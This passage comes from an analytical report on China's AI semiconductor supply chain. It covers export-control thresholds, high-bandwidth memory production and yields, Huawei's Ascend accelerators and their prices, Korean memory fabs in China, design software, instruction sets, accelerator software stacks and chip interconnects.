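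At 224 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30 billion transistor limit allows about 134 mm² of silicon. Xiaomi's 109 mm² XRING O1 would count as having about 24 billion transistors and pass. A 665 mm² Ascend die at the density of TSMC's N6 would count as having about 72 billion and fail, regardless of its stated purpose. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

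A size limit is harder to evade than a rule that relies on the customer's description of a chip, but it doesn't identify the real buyer of a small chip. Huawei obtained its Ascend dies partly through another designer, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei also used shell companies to get network switches and a 5 nm server processor from TSMC, which would have left more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

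Since the rule of 19 November 2026, the Chinese designers affected have needed a US licence for any chip at 16 nm or below, and a low transistor count no longer exempts them. Many accelerator designers had already moved to Chinese manufacturers. A Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that TSMC and Samsung used to be their default manufacturers, but that "all these Chinese chip developers have turned to domestic manufacturing partners".

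*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese-designed chips will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026. The designers of these chips will depend more on SMIC and Hua Hong to make them as they lose access to TSMC.

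## High-bandwidth memory

Most AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as processor dies, and Chinese companies have even more trouble getting HBM than getting the dies. CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese companies, sell ordinary memory in large quantities, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM and also run large factories for ordinary memory inside China.

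### Why accelerators need fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory again. If the weights fill the memory, the number of complete readings a second is the memory's bandwidth divided by its capacity. Epoch AI gives figures for two Huawei accelerators, each with 128 GB:

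Ascend 950PR: 1,600 GB/s ÷ 128 GB = 12.5 readings a second

Ascend 910C: 3,200 GB/s ÷ 128 GB = 25 readings a second

The older 910C can generate text up to twice as fast as the 950PR because it has HBM and the 950PR probably doesn't. Reading the model's weights from memory once can serve many users, but each user still has to wait for that read, and a faster processor would not shorten the wait. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, which speeds up both accelerators by the same factor.

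Reading a user's question needs less memory bandwidth than writing an answer, because the accelerator can process all the question's tokens together and so does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading questions. It offers the 950DT, which has 144 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, for writing answers and for training.

HBM is fast because it has so many wires:

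bandwidth = number of data wires × speed of each wire / 8

A stack of HBM3E, the generation that CXMT is now trying to make, has 1,024 data wires. Each wire carries 9.2 gigabits a second, so the stack carries about 1,180 GB/s (1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8, since a byte is eight bits). Such dense wiring works only over very short distances, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the layout of Nvidia's H100, which has six places for stacks around the processor, five with working memory and one with a dummy.

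### Making a stack

1. The memory company makes dies of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones.
2. Etching machines cut thousands of narrow holes into each die, and other machines fill them with copper. CXMT's dies have about 3,000 each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item.
3. The company fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down its back until the ends of the copper wires show. The remaining silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.
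4. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and throws away the bad ones.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or more dies on a base die, using heat and pressure to join each to the one below.
6. A packaging company mounts the finished stacks beside the processor.

A company that has made only ordinary DRAM has to learn the drilling, thinning and bonding from the beginning. Bonding is the least forgiving, because one bad joint can waste a whole stack of good dies. If each layer bonds successfully 96 per cent of the time, the share of stacks that work is:

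8 layers: 0.96⁸ ≈ 72%

12 layers: 0.96¹² ≈ 61%

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* therefore warned that assembly could limit Chinese HBM even if the dies were good enough. CXMT's early results suggest that the dies are the bigger problem. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. HardverFokusz.hu divides the loss into two parts, with a yield of about 30 per cent for making the dies and 70 per cent for the later steps:

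30% × 70% = 21%

The product fits the Reuters range, but a single news item is thin support for the division.

Export controls have made the machines harder for China to get, but some are still available. According to Patel and colleagues, China cannot legally buy the advanced bonding machines that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3, but older machines can do the same job more slowly and at little extra cost. Japanese suppliers were still selling China equipment for the copper wires in 2025. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also learning to drill and stack, so CXMT could send its wafers to them if the US restricted CXMT alone.

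### The control of December 2024 and the stockpile

In December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM to China, and the foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to Samsung and SK Hynix. The restriction applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which includes HBM2E, an older generation. Patel and colleagues describe it as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

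Buyers had months of warning because officials and the press had discussed the restriction in advance. Samsung also had HBM to spare because it was struggling to sell it to the makers of Western accelerators. The warning and Samsung's spare supply both helped China build up its stockpile. Smugglers have brought in more HBM since then, but nobody has established how much.

The number of accelerators that a stock can supply is:

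accelerators = stacks × share that work / stacks per accelerator

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* uses the same method to estimate that China will produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators if 70 per cent of them work. Huawei's 910C takes eight stacks, so that result is possible only if "dies" means complete stacks.

| Supply of HBM | Stacks | Share that work | Accelerators with eight stacks |
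|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's shipments in December 2024, before the deadline; Patel and colleagues | 7 million | 100% | 875,000 |
| All foreign HBM obtained by September 2025; Patel and colleagues | 13 million | 100% | 1.6 million |
| CXMT's output in 2026, as forecast in 2025; Patel and colleagues | 2 million | Already deducted | 250,000 |
| Chinese output in 2026; AI Frontiers | 7 million | 70% | 610,000 |
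| The same output at CXMT's reported yield | 7 million | 25% | 220,000 |

The last row is probably the most realistic estimate for Chinese HBM. It is close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC, a Wuhan company linked to YMTC.

Most of the stockpiled Samsung memory, however, was HBM2E, which does not suit the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest in 910Cs. Newer accelerators also need more memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the next Ascend, the 960DT, will have 288 GB at 9,600 GB/s. Eight of the largest HBM3E stacks, with 36 GB and 1,200 GB/s each, would provide both the capacity and the bandwidth. CXMT's eight-layer stacks are slower and probably hold 24 GB each, so Huawei would need twelve to reach 288 GB.

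### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT, based in Hefei, is already a major producer of ordinary DRAM. It was the fourth-largest supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10 per cent of world DRAM revenue according to Counterpoint Research figures that Popa cites. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* puts its 2025 revenue at more than 55 billion yuan, up 130 per cent in a year. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM process in September 2026.

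High memory prices account for some of this growth. Ang (2026) reports in *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* that, after CXMT's stock market listing, experts disagreed about whether the rise in its share price reflected a temporary shortage or a lasting shift towards Chinese suppliers. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it parts of the manufacturing process. As of September 2025, CXMT was not on the Entity List, although it had stockpiled years' worth of machines in case the US added it.

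CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese accelerator designers, and in late October it expected to begin limited production within two months. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, one person told Reuters, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign products. CXMT has enough wafers. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at about 250,000 a month in 2025 and calculate that less than half of China's DRAM capacity could supply tens of millions of stacks a year. But CXMT lacks sufficient yield and converted production lines. While ordinary DRAM is scarce and profitable, it also forgoes substantial income on every wafer it uses for faulty HBM.

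YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND, the memory that keeps data in phones and storage drives when the power is off. Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* cites an industry source who said that YMTC's output had passed 10 per cent of the world market and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. The company has finished one new factory and plans two more. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that YMTC will use half of a new plant for DRAM and is expected to concentrate on assembling HBM. YMTC already makes NAND by bonding wafers together, which gives it a good starting point.

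### Huawei's memory without a named maker

Huawei calls the memory in its 950PR chip HiBL 1.0 and the memory in its 950DT chip HiZQ 2.0, but has not disclosed who makes either. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is close to ordinary phone memory and may come from CXMT. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. HiZQ is harder to identify, but it could come from CXMT or XMC, or be smuggled foreign memory.

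Huawei is also designing a new kind of stack. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that the draft programme of the February 2027 ISSCC conference lists a paper on it. According to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026), the stack will have 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. Each wire would then need to run at only 2.3 gigabits a second to match an HBM3E stack's bandwidth, which should make the dies easier to manufacture.

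The difficulty would move to assembly, because Huawei's method bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them, so bad dies can't be removed first. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, about 59 per cent of the stacks (0.9⁵) will have five good dies. At the 30 per cent reported for CXMT, about 0.2 per cent would, although spare circuits could rescue some stacks. Even if a conference paper shows that the design works, a factory may not be able to make it cheaply.

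### Dearer Ascends

The prices of Chinese accelerators rose sharply in 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives these figures for September:

| Accelerator | Earlier price | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan |
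| Ascend 950DT | 20–50% rise from July quotes | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,255) |

The sources blamed the price rises on HBM, for which Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price abroad. HBM can't be the whole explanation, because the 950PR probably has none and its price rose by a third, while the 910C's rose by less than a quarter. Ordinary memory has also become more expensive, and Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have few other choices.

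Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would sell for about $20,000, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a report by The Information. Peddie dates the request to early December, but Stan's article appeared on 4 November. A Shenzhen broker said an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the eight stacks in a 960DT would cost about $32,000, nearly as much as a complete 950DT. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

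### Whether memory or processor dies set the limit

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of its best accelerators Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, including some with smuggled HBM. At 25 accelerators a wafer, their processor dies would take about 1,100 of SMIC's wafers a month, and under 3,000 even if SMIC's defect rate were about twice as high. The lowest estimate of China's advanced output is just under 20,000 wafers a month.

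Another thousand wafers a month would supply dies for 300,000 more accelerators a year. Even at four stacks each, they would need 1.2 million stacks of HBM, more than half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in all of 2026. Beijing's priorities in trade talks also suggest that HBM is a tighter limit than die production. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

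Smaller designers may still run out of processor dies before HBM, because Huawei has priority at SMIC. The 950PR does not need HBM, so its output also depends on processor dies, along with ordinary memory. The evidence is therefore largely consistent with Liang and Li's view that SMIC is the more immediate limit, since they were considering fifteen chip companies competing for its wafers.

The main limit on Huawei's total computing power will probably shift from the supply of HBM to the computing power its chips deliver per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly three times to nine. Chinese memory makers could therefore catch up a long way while Huawei's total computing power stays far below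 Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### South Korean factories on Chinese soil

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian factory from Intel in a $9 billion deal. The owners of these plants belong to the US-aligned chain, but the plants operate under Chinese law and need American machines.

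When the US restricted equipment for advanced chip factories in China, it at first exempted foreign-owned ones. Samsung and SK Hynix later received validated end-user status, a standing permission to import approved American equipment without a licence for each shipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew this permission, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that it has been replaced by annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment.

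The companies had not received their 2027 licences by 9 December 2026, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). The draft MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned factories would not remove the licence requirement.

The US government wants the licences to keep the factories running without improving them. That distinction is hard to maintain because replacement machines are often better than the old ones. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are spending more on equipment in China through 2027 to upgrade existing lines, while access to Western machines becomes less predictable.

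If the licences lapsed, the factories could keep producing with their installed machines, but without new equipment they would gradually fall behind on cost. An industry expert told 권 that the factories make a great deal of memory, though not the companies' most advanced products, and need constant upgrades to stay competitive. Selling them would also be difficult. The expert thought a sale under these restrictions would bring a poor price and might displease Washington.

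The United States could lose investment at home. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York State, partly with earnings from an expanded plant in Dalian. It asked for licences to fill empty space at Dalian with American machines. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler opposed any upgrade or expansion in China, though the department did not formally refuse the licences. Reuters reported on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, but Solidigm says it has made no decision. American toolmakers would also lose sales. The South Korean factories might buy Chinese machines instead, which would give companies such as Naura the experienced customers they need to improve.

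China would lose some of the memory made on its territory, and possibly jobs, during a worldwide shortage. CXMT and YMTC would gain customers but could not quickly replace the lost output.

Beijing may soon have its own licence requirement. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's patents for bonding NAND wafers. A draft Chinese rule would require government approval to export this technology, though not the finished chips, according to Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*. The two South Korean companies would then need Washington's approval for machines in China and Beijing's approval for a manufacturing method they want to use in their own chips.

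## Chip design: tools, instruction sets and programming software

A Chinese company with enough wafers and memory still has to design its chips, and its customers have to be able to program them. An embargo affects design tools, instruction sets and programming software in very different ways, because suppliers can take back some of them after delivery but not others.

### What design software does

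Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, describe how electronic design automation (EDA) programs take a design from code to finished layout:

1. A synthesis program converts the code into a network of standard cells.
2. A place-and-route program positions the cells and draws the wires between them, which takes two or three months of repeated attempts.
3. Sign-off programs check that signals arrive on time and that every part of the chip gets enough power, at many combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation.
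4. A physical verification program checks that the layout obeys the foundry's rules and matches the intended circuit.
5. The designer sends the finished layout to the foundry.

Alongside these steps, engineers simulate the design to check that it computes the right answers. This verification takes 60 to 70 per cent of design time, and an advanced chip takes one to two years to design. Correcting a mistake after manufacture costs $50–100 million at the newest nodes and delays the chip by six to twelve months.

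These programs can do little without data from the foundry. A timing program, for example, needs data on how much the wires in a particular process resist and delay a signal. Foundries supply this information in a process design kit (PDK). According to *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026), a full kit contains electrical data for the wires, measured behaviour for the standard cells, and the design rules. At 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules, and a layout that follows TSMC's rules would be useless at SMIC.

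Foundries start developing each kit with the EDA companies about two years before production, and they tell their customers which programs to use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Calibre, a program owned by Siemens. *EDA* (2025), a Chinese brokerage report, claims that TSMC's 5 nm kit works only with Synopsys and Cadence tools, which can't be quite right if TSMC also requires Calibre. A new EDA company clearly needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good programs, and Chinese companies are more likely to get that cooperation from SMIC than from TSMC.

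### The cut-off of May 2025

Huawei lost access to American electronic design automation (EDA) tools after the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. Since August 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also required an export licence for software that designs gate-all-around transistors, the kind TSMC uses at 2 nm.

In late May 2025 BIS went much further. Its letters to the three main suppliers required a licence to send a broad range of EDA software and technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. A guide by the law firm Kirkland, *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), explains that BIS had traditionally used such letters to restrict sales to particular organisations, not to a whole country. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).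 It reportedly ordered its staff in China to halt sales and services (Tom's Hardware, *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance*).

BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. By the next day, Siemens had restored full access for its Chinese customers and resumed sales and support, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the reversal as part of an agreement in which both countries eased restrictions on critical technologies. Kirkland had already connected the letters to the dispute over Chinese rare earths, so the US probably used EDA as leverage, much as it did the H20.

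EDA suppliers can withdraw their product after delivery, but only gradually. Kirkland notes that the 2025 restrictions did not affect programs already installed on customers' own computers in China, but updates, patches and other services had to stop. Most customers now rent their software, and Kundojjala and colleagues point out that they lose access when they stop paying. Under the older permanent licences, they could keep using the last version. In a long embargo, a Chinese designer would therefore lose support first, then the programs when its contract expired. A pirated copy would lack the updates needed for a new process. The 2025 restrictions lasted less than six weeks, far less time than it takes to design a chip, which was too short to show much about how designers would cope.

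Suppliers also have limited control over who uses software they have already delivered. Cadence sold design tools to CSCC, a company linked to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS found that Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts, and the tools it already had, to Phytium, another company linked to the university. Cadence pleaded guilty to export violations in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million. The penalty will make other suppliers more careful, but it did not recover the tools.

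Huawei's experience is the best evidence of how a long embargo affects chip design. Huawei has designed several generations of Kirin and Ascend chips since 2019, and in March 2023 it announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and older nodes. It has not disclosed which programs it used to design its 7 nm chips, which may include old versions of American software. Few other Chinese companies have enough engineers to fill gaps in the available tools themselves.

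The US rule of November 2026 applies at a later stage, manufacturing. Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes nothing on EDA. A Chinese company can therefore generally still rent the software to design a 5 nm chip, but it needs a US licence before TSMC will make the chip.

### Empyrean and other Chinese suppliers

Synopsys had 32 per cent of the world EDA market in 2024, Cadence 29 per cent and Siemens 13 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). The article also cites an estimate that the three companies have more than 80 per cent of the market in China. That would leave less than 20 per cent for all other suppliers, which is consistent with TrendForce's estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of that market passed 10 per cent in 2024.

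The largest Chinese supplier is Empyrean, in Beijing. Its auditor, 大信会计师事务所, reports revenue of 1.32 billion yuan for 2025, or less than $200 million. Synopsys had about $8 billion, including Ansys, a simulation company it bought that year. 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, forecast that the Chinese market would grow by 20 per cent to 22.2 billion yuan in 2026, which puts it at 18.5 billion in 2025. Empyrean's share would then be:

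1.32 / 18.5 ≈ 7%

Revenue at Empyrean, China's leading supplier of design tools, grew by only 8.4 per cent in 2025, the year of the cut-off. If the market was already growing at close to 20 per cent, Empyrean lost share. Smaller Chinese companies may have gained instead, and customers often need years to change tools.

Synopsys's figures look better for the Chinese suppliers. Its sales in China fell by 22 per cent in its 2025 financial year, excluding Ansys, and its managers said that the customers it could not serve usually turned to local companies. But in the same year Cadence's sales in China grew faster than it had forecast, so some of Synopsys's lost business may have gone to another American company.

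Empyrean is strongest in tools for analogue chips and display panels, but AI accelerators are digital chips. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, identifies gaps in Empyrean's verification, place-and-route and logic optimisation tools. The verification gap is the most serious because verification takes most of a designer's time.

Empyrean is trying to acquire the tools it lacks. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that the company plans to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in simplifying digital circuits. TrendForce reports that Empyrean also bought 7.78 per cent of S2C, which makes machines that emulate a chip before it is manufactured. Its bid for a third company, Xpeedic, failed. The big three also grew by acquisition, which can be less risky than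 writing new software from scratch. Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, was the largest EDA company in the late 1980s when it tried to rewrite all its software. The new version was years late and full of faults, and Mentor never regained its lead.

Univista, a Shanghai company founded by former Synopsys and Cadence employees, may be ahead of Empyrean in digital verification. The trade publication EE Times China considers it the only Chinese supplier whose products cover the whole process. Chinese tools in general are moving from 28 nm towards 14 nm, which is still well short of SMIC's most advanced process. Tom's Hardware reports that the state is redirecting its third chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, towards lithography and EDA.

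Stacked chips may be a better opportunity for Chinese toolmakers, because tools for designing them are less established. Empyrean has released Argus, a program that checks stacked layouts, and Peking University showed a prototype design tool for Huawei's LogicFolding one day after Huawei presented the plan behind it. Analysts still expect it to be hard to catch up with US rivals, according to Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*.

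### Instruction sets and finished cores

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor can carry out, and the pattern of ones and zeros for each. A core is a circuit that carries out those commands. Companies can build very different cores for the same instruction set, and all will run the same programs. In AI servers, the choice of instruction set mainly concerns the ordinary processors that run the operating system and pass data to the accelerators. Nvidia's and Huawei's accelerators have their own instruction sets.

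| Instruction set | Who controls it | Chinese users | What a foreign supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | Intel and AMD (US) | Hygon, Zhaoxin | Newer core designs, licences |
| Arm | Arm (UK) | Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi | Newer core designs, future versions |
| LoongArch | Loongson (China) | Loongson | Nothing in the instruction set itself |
| RISC-V | RISC-V International (Switzerland); free to use | Alibaba, Chinese Academy of Sciences and many others | Commercial core designs |

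Intel and AMD rarely license x86 to anyone else. AMD made an exception in 2016, when it licensed its Zen core to a joint venture with the Chinese company Hygon. BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, and AMD stopped providing newer designs. But AMD could not take back the Zen design, and Hygon continued to sell and develop processors based on it.

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. One gives the customer a finished core, such as those in Xiaomi's XRING O1. The other lets the customer design its own core for Arm's instruction set, as Huawei does. Arm suspended work with Huawei in May 2019 because Arm's designs contained American technology, then resumed some of it after concluding that the relevant versions of the instruction set were of British origin. Huawei has used its own cores in its more recent processors. Alibaba wanted Arm's fastest server cores in 2022, but the Financial Times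 reported that Arm did not sell them because it expected the US and British governments to refuse export licences.

An instruction set is a document of rules, and a company that has studied it can design a core without further help. A finished core is detailed, tested circuit code that took years of work, and its owner can keep that code secret and sell it only to approved customers.

In 2021 Loongson, a Beijing company that had used the American MIPS instruction set, introduced its own, LoongArch, which needs no foreign licence. Developers have to adapt programs written for other instruction sets or run them through a translator, which is usually slower. The Chinese government can require its own offices to buy LoongArch computers, but it cannot make foreign developers support them.

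RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. Anyone can download and use the specification for free. The EAR generally exempts published technology from export controls, and no government could delete the copies that Chinese engineers already have. The organisation that maintains RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly to reassure members who feared American restrictions.

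RISC-V does not make a company independent of foreign suppliers, though. Libnanews' *RISC-V* (2026) makes this point about manufacturing, and it also applies to design tools. A company still needs a processor core, which it can design itself or buy, subject to export rules, from a supplier such as the American firm SiFive. Some Chinese developers have published their core designs, including Alibaba's XuanTie C910 and the XiangShan cores from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A complete published core is as hard to embargo as the instruction set.

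Chinese companies use RISC-V widely, but mostly in small chips that control simple devices and do not compete with server processors. According to Chinese state media, China accounted for about half of the 10 billion RISC-V chips shipped worldwide in 2022. In March 2025 Reuters reported that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to promote RISC-V across the country.

In October 2023, US Representative Michael McCaul proposed requiring American people and companies to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The following month, 18 members of Congress asked the Biden administration how it would stop China from dominating the technology. The Commerce Department replied in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but it also worried about harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November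 2026 rule does not include a restriction on working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V.

McCaul's proposal could slow Chinese companies by depriving them of American expertise and future contributions, but it could not stop them from using the current standard. If Americans had to leave the joint working groups, the two sides might add incompatible extensions, which could split the standard they now share. American companies have an interest in preventing this. Nvidia, for example, uses RISC-V cores to manage its GPUs, and it announced at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that its accelerator software would support RISC-V host processors.

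Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning said in July 2026 that companies around the world were still building RISC-V as one ecosystem (Shen 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). Alibaba benefits if others believe this, but Nvidia's support is independent evidence for it.

### How software reaches an accelerator

A researcher writes a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, without specifying how the chip should do the arithmetic. Several layers of software fill in the details.

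| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets people write models in ordinary code | PyTorch | PyTorch with a plug-in, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Compiler | Translates operations into instructions for the chip and combines some of them | CUDA compiler | CANN compiler |
| Kernel library | Provides fast, ready-made programs for common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | CANN operator libraries |
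| Driver | Loads programs onto the chip and manages its memory | Nvidia driver | Ascend driver |

The most common operation in a neural network is the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. The researcher writes it as one line of PyTorch. PyTorch calls a kernel, a program from the kernel library that divides the tables into tiles small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. The driver sends the kernel to the accelerator. A badly written kernel gives the same answer but may leave most of the chip idle until data arrives.

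Kernels depend heavily on the hardware. Ascend chips have separate units for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, and the programmer has to schedule how data moves between them. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU therefore needs rewriting before it runs well on an Ascend chip.

CUDA, Nvidia's platform, has been available since 2007 and has had far longer to accumulate kernels, tools and experienced programmers. Nvidia gives most of it away but keeps important parts of the source code secret. Its licence forbids reverse-engineering CUDA's output to translate it for other companies' chips. CUDA would be hard to withdraw from existing users because installed copies can run without contacting Nvidia. An embargo on updates would hurt users more over time, as they missed new kernels and support for newer GPUs, although a Chinese company that cannot buy those GPUs has little use for the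 support.

CANN plays the same role for Huawei's chips. Engineers told the Financial Times in 2024 that it was unstable and difficult to use, and when a program failed they could not read Huawei's code to find out why. In August 2025 Huawei said it would open-source CANN, and it later set a deadline of the end of that year. It promised to publish most of the code, but for the compiler and the chip's virtual instruction set it promised only the interfaces. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) calls the platform fully open, which is more than Huawei originally promised.

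Huawei had little to lose by opening CANN, since it earns its money from hardware. Customers can now fix faults and write kernels that Huawei has no time to write. Huawei also opened CANN to train programmers. At a conference in October 2026, Huawei's head of CANN, Shao Lixin, described free online access to development tools, courses with universities, and an AI assistant that writes and repairs code. Companies and universities can join special interest groups and help develop the platform under a technical steering committee. These arrangements show that Huawei is investing in CANN, but not how many people use it regularly.

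The AI company DeepSeek's work is better evidence that outsiders can write good Ascend software. On 30 September 2026 it published tools for Ascend that match, one for one, those it had published for Nvidia. They include libraries for multiplying matrices, for communication between chips, and for the attention step in which a language model relates words to each other. DeepSeek says several key tests came close to the hardware's maximum speed, according to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek ran these tests itself. Its engineers also had a great deal of help from Huawei, so an ordinary company may get much less out of the same chips.

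The release also includes an Ascend version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Programmers describe an operation at a higher level, and the compiler handles more of the details of each chip. DeepSeek had already used TileLang for most of the kernels it used to train its V4 models on Nvidia chips. Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, notes that the new tools build on Huawei's CANN platform rather than replace it. They also make it easier to maintain one body of code for Huawei and Nvidia chips. DeepSeek presents TileLang as a step towards software under China's control, but it could also keep Chinese and American accelerators more compatible.

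### Links between chips

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so a group of chips shares the work and exchanges results many times for each piece of text. Slow links leave the processors idle. Nvidia connects its GPUs with NVLink, which gives each of its Rubin chips 3.6 terabytes a second (TB/s) of bandwidth, twice as much as the previous generation. Huawei's equivalent is UnifiedBus, with 2 TB/s for each Ascend 950. Multiplying by the number of chips in one system gives:

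Nvidia rack: 72 × 3.6 ≈ 260 TB/s

Huawei Atlas 950: 8,192 × 2 ≈ 16,400 TB/s

Huawei's total is much larger mainly because the full system has more than a hundred times as many chips. For a single chip, UnifiedBus is slower. Huawei needs large groups of chips because each Ascend does much less arithmetic than a Rubin. Larger groups use more cables and switches and have more parts that can fail. Huawei and DeepSeek are jointly developing a smaller system with 128 Ascend 950s.

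NVLink is proprietary, but since 2025 Nvidia has licensed it to selected partners for use with their own processors. If Nvidia refuses further sales, customers' existing systems will keep working but will be hard to expand. Huawei published the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification in September 2025 so that other companies could build compatible parts. Anyone with a copy can keep using that version, but Huawei has the most influence over the next one, which may discourage competitors such as Alibaba from adopting UnifiedBus.

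A third link, UALink, has backers on both sides. AMD, Intel and other American companies developed it as an open alternative to NVLink, and Alibaba joined the board of its consortium in January 2025. Both sides also use Ethernet to connect larger groups of machines.

### Separate standards and shared ones

Separate standards are forming closest to the accelerator. Ascend kernels use CANN, while Nvidia kernels use CUDA. UnifiedBus and NVLink cannot connect directly to each other. Chinese programmers also have less reason to write for CUDA as their companies install fewer Nvidia chips. Deng reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026.

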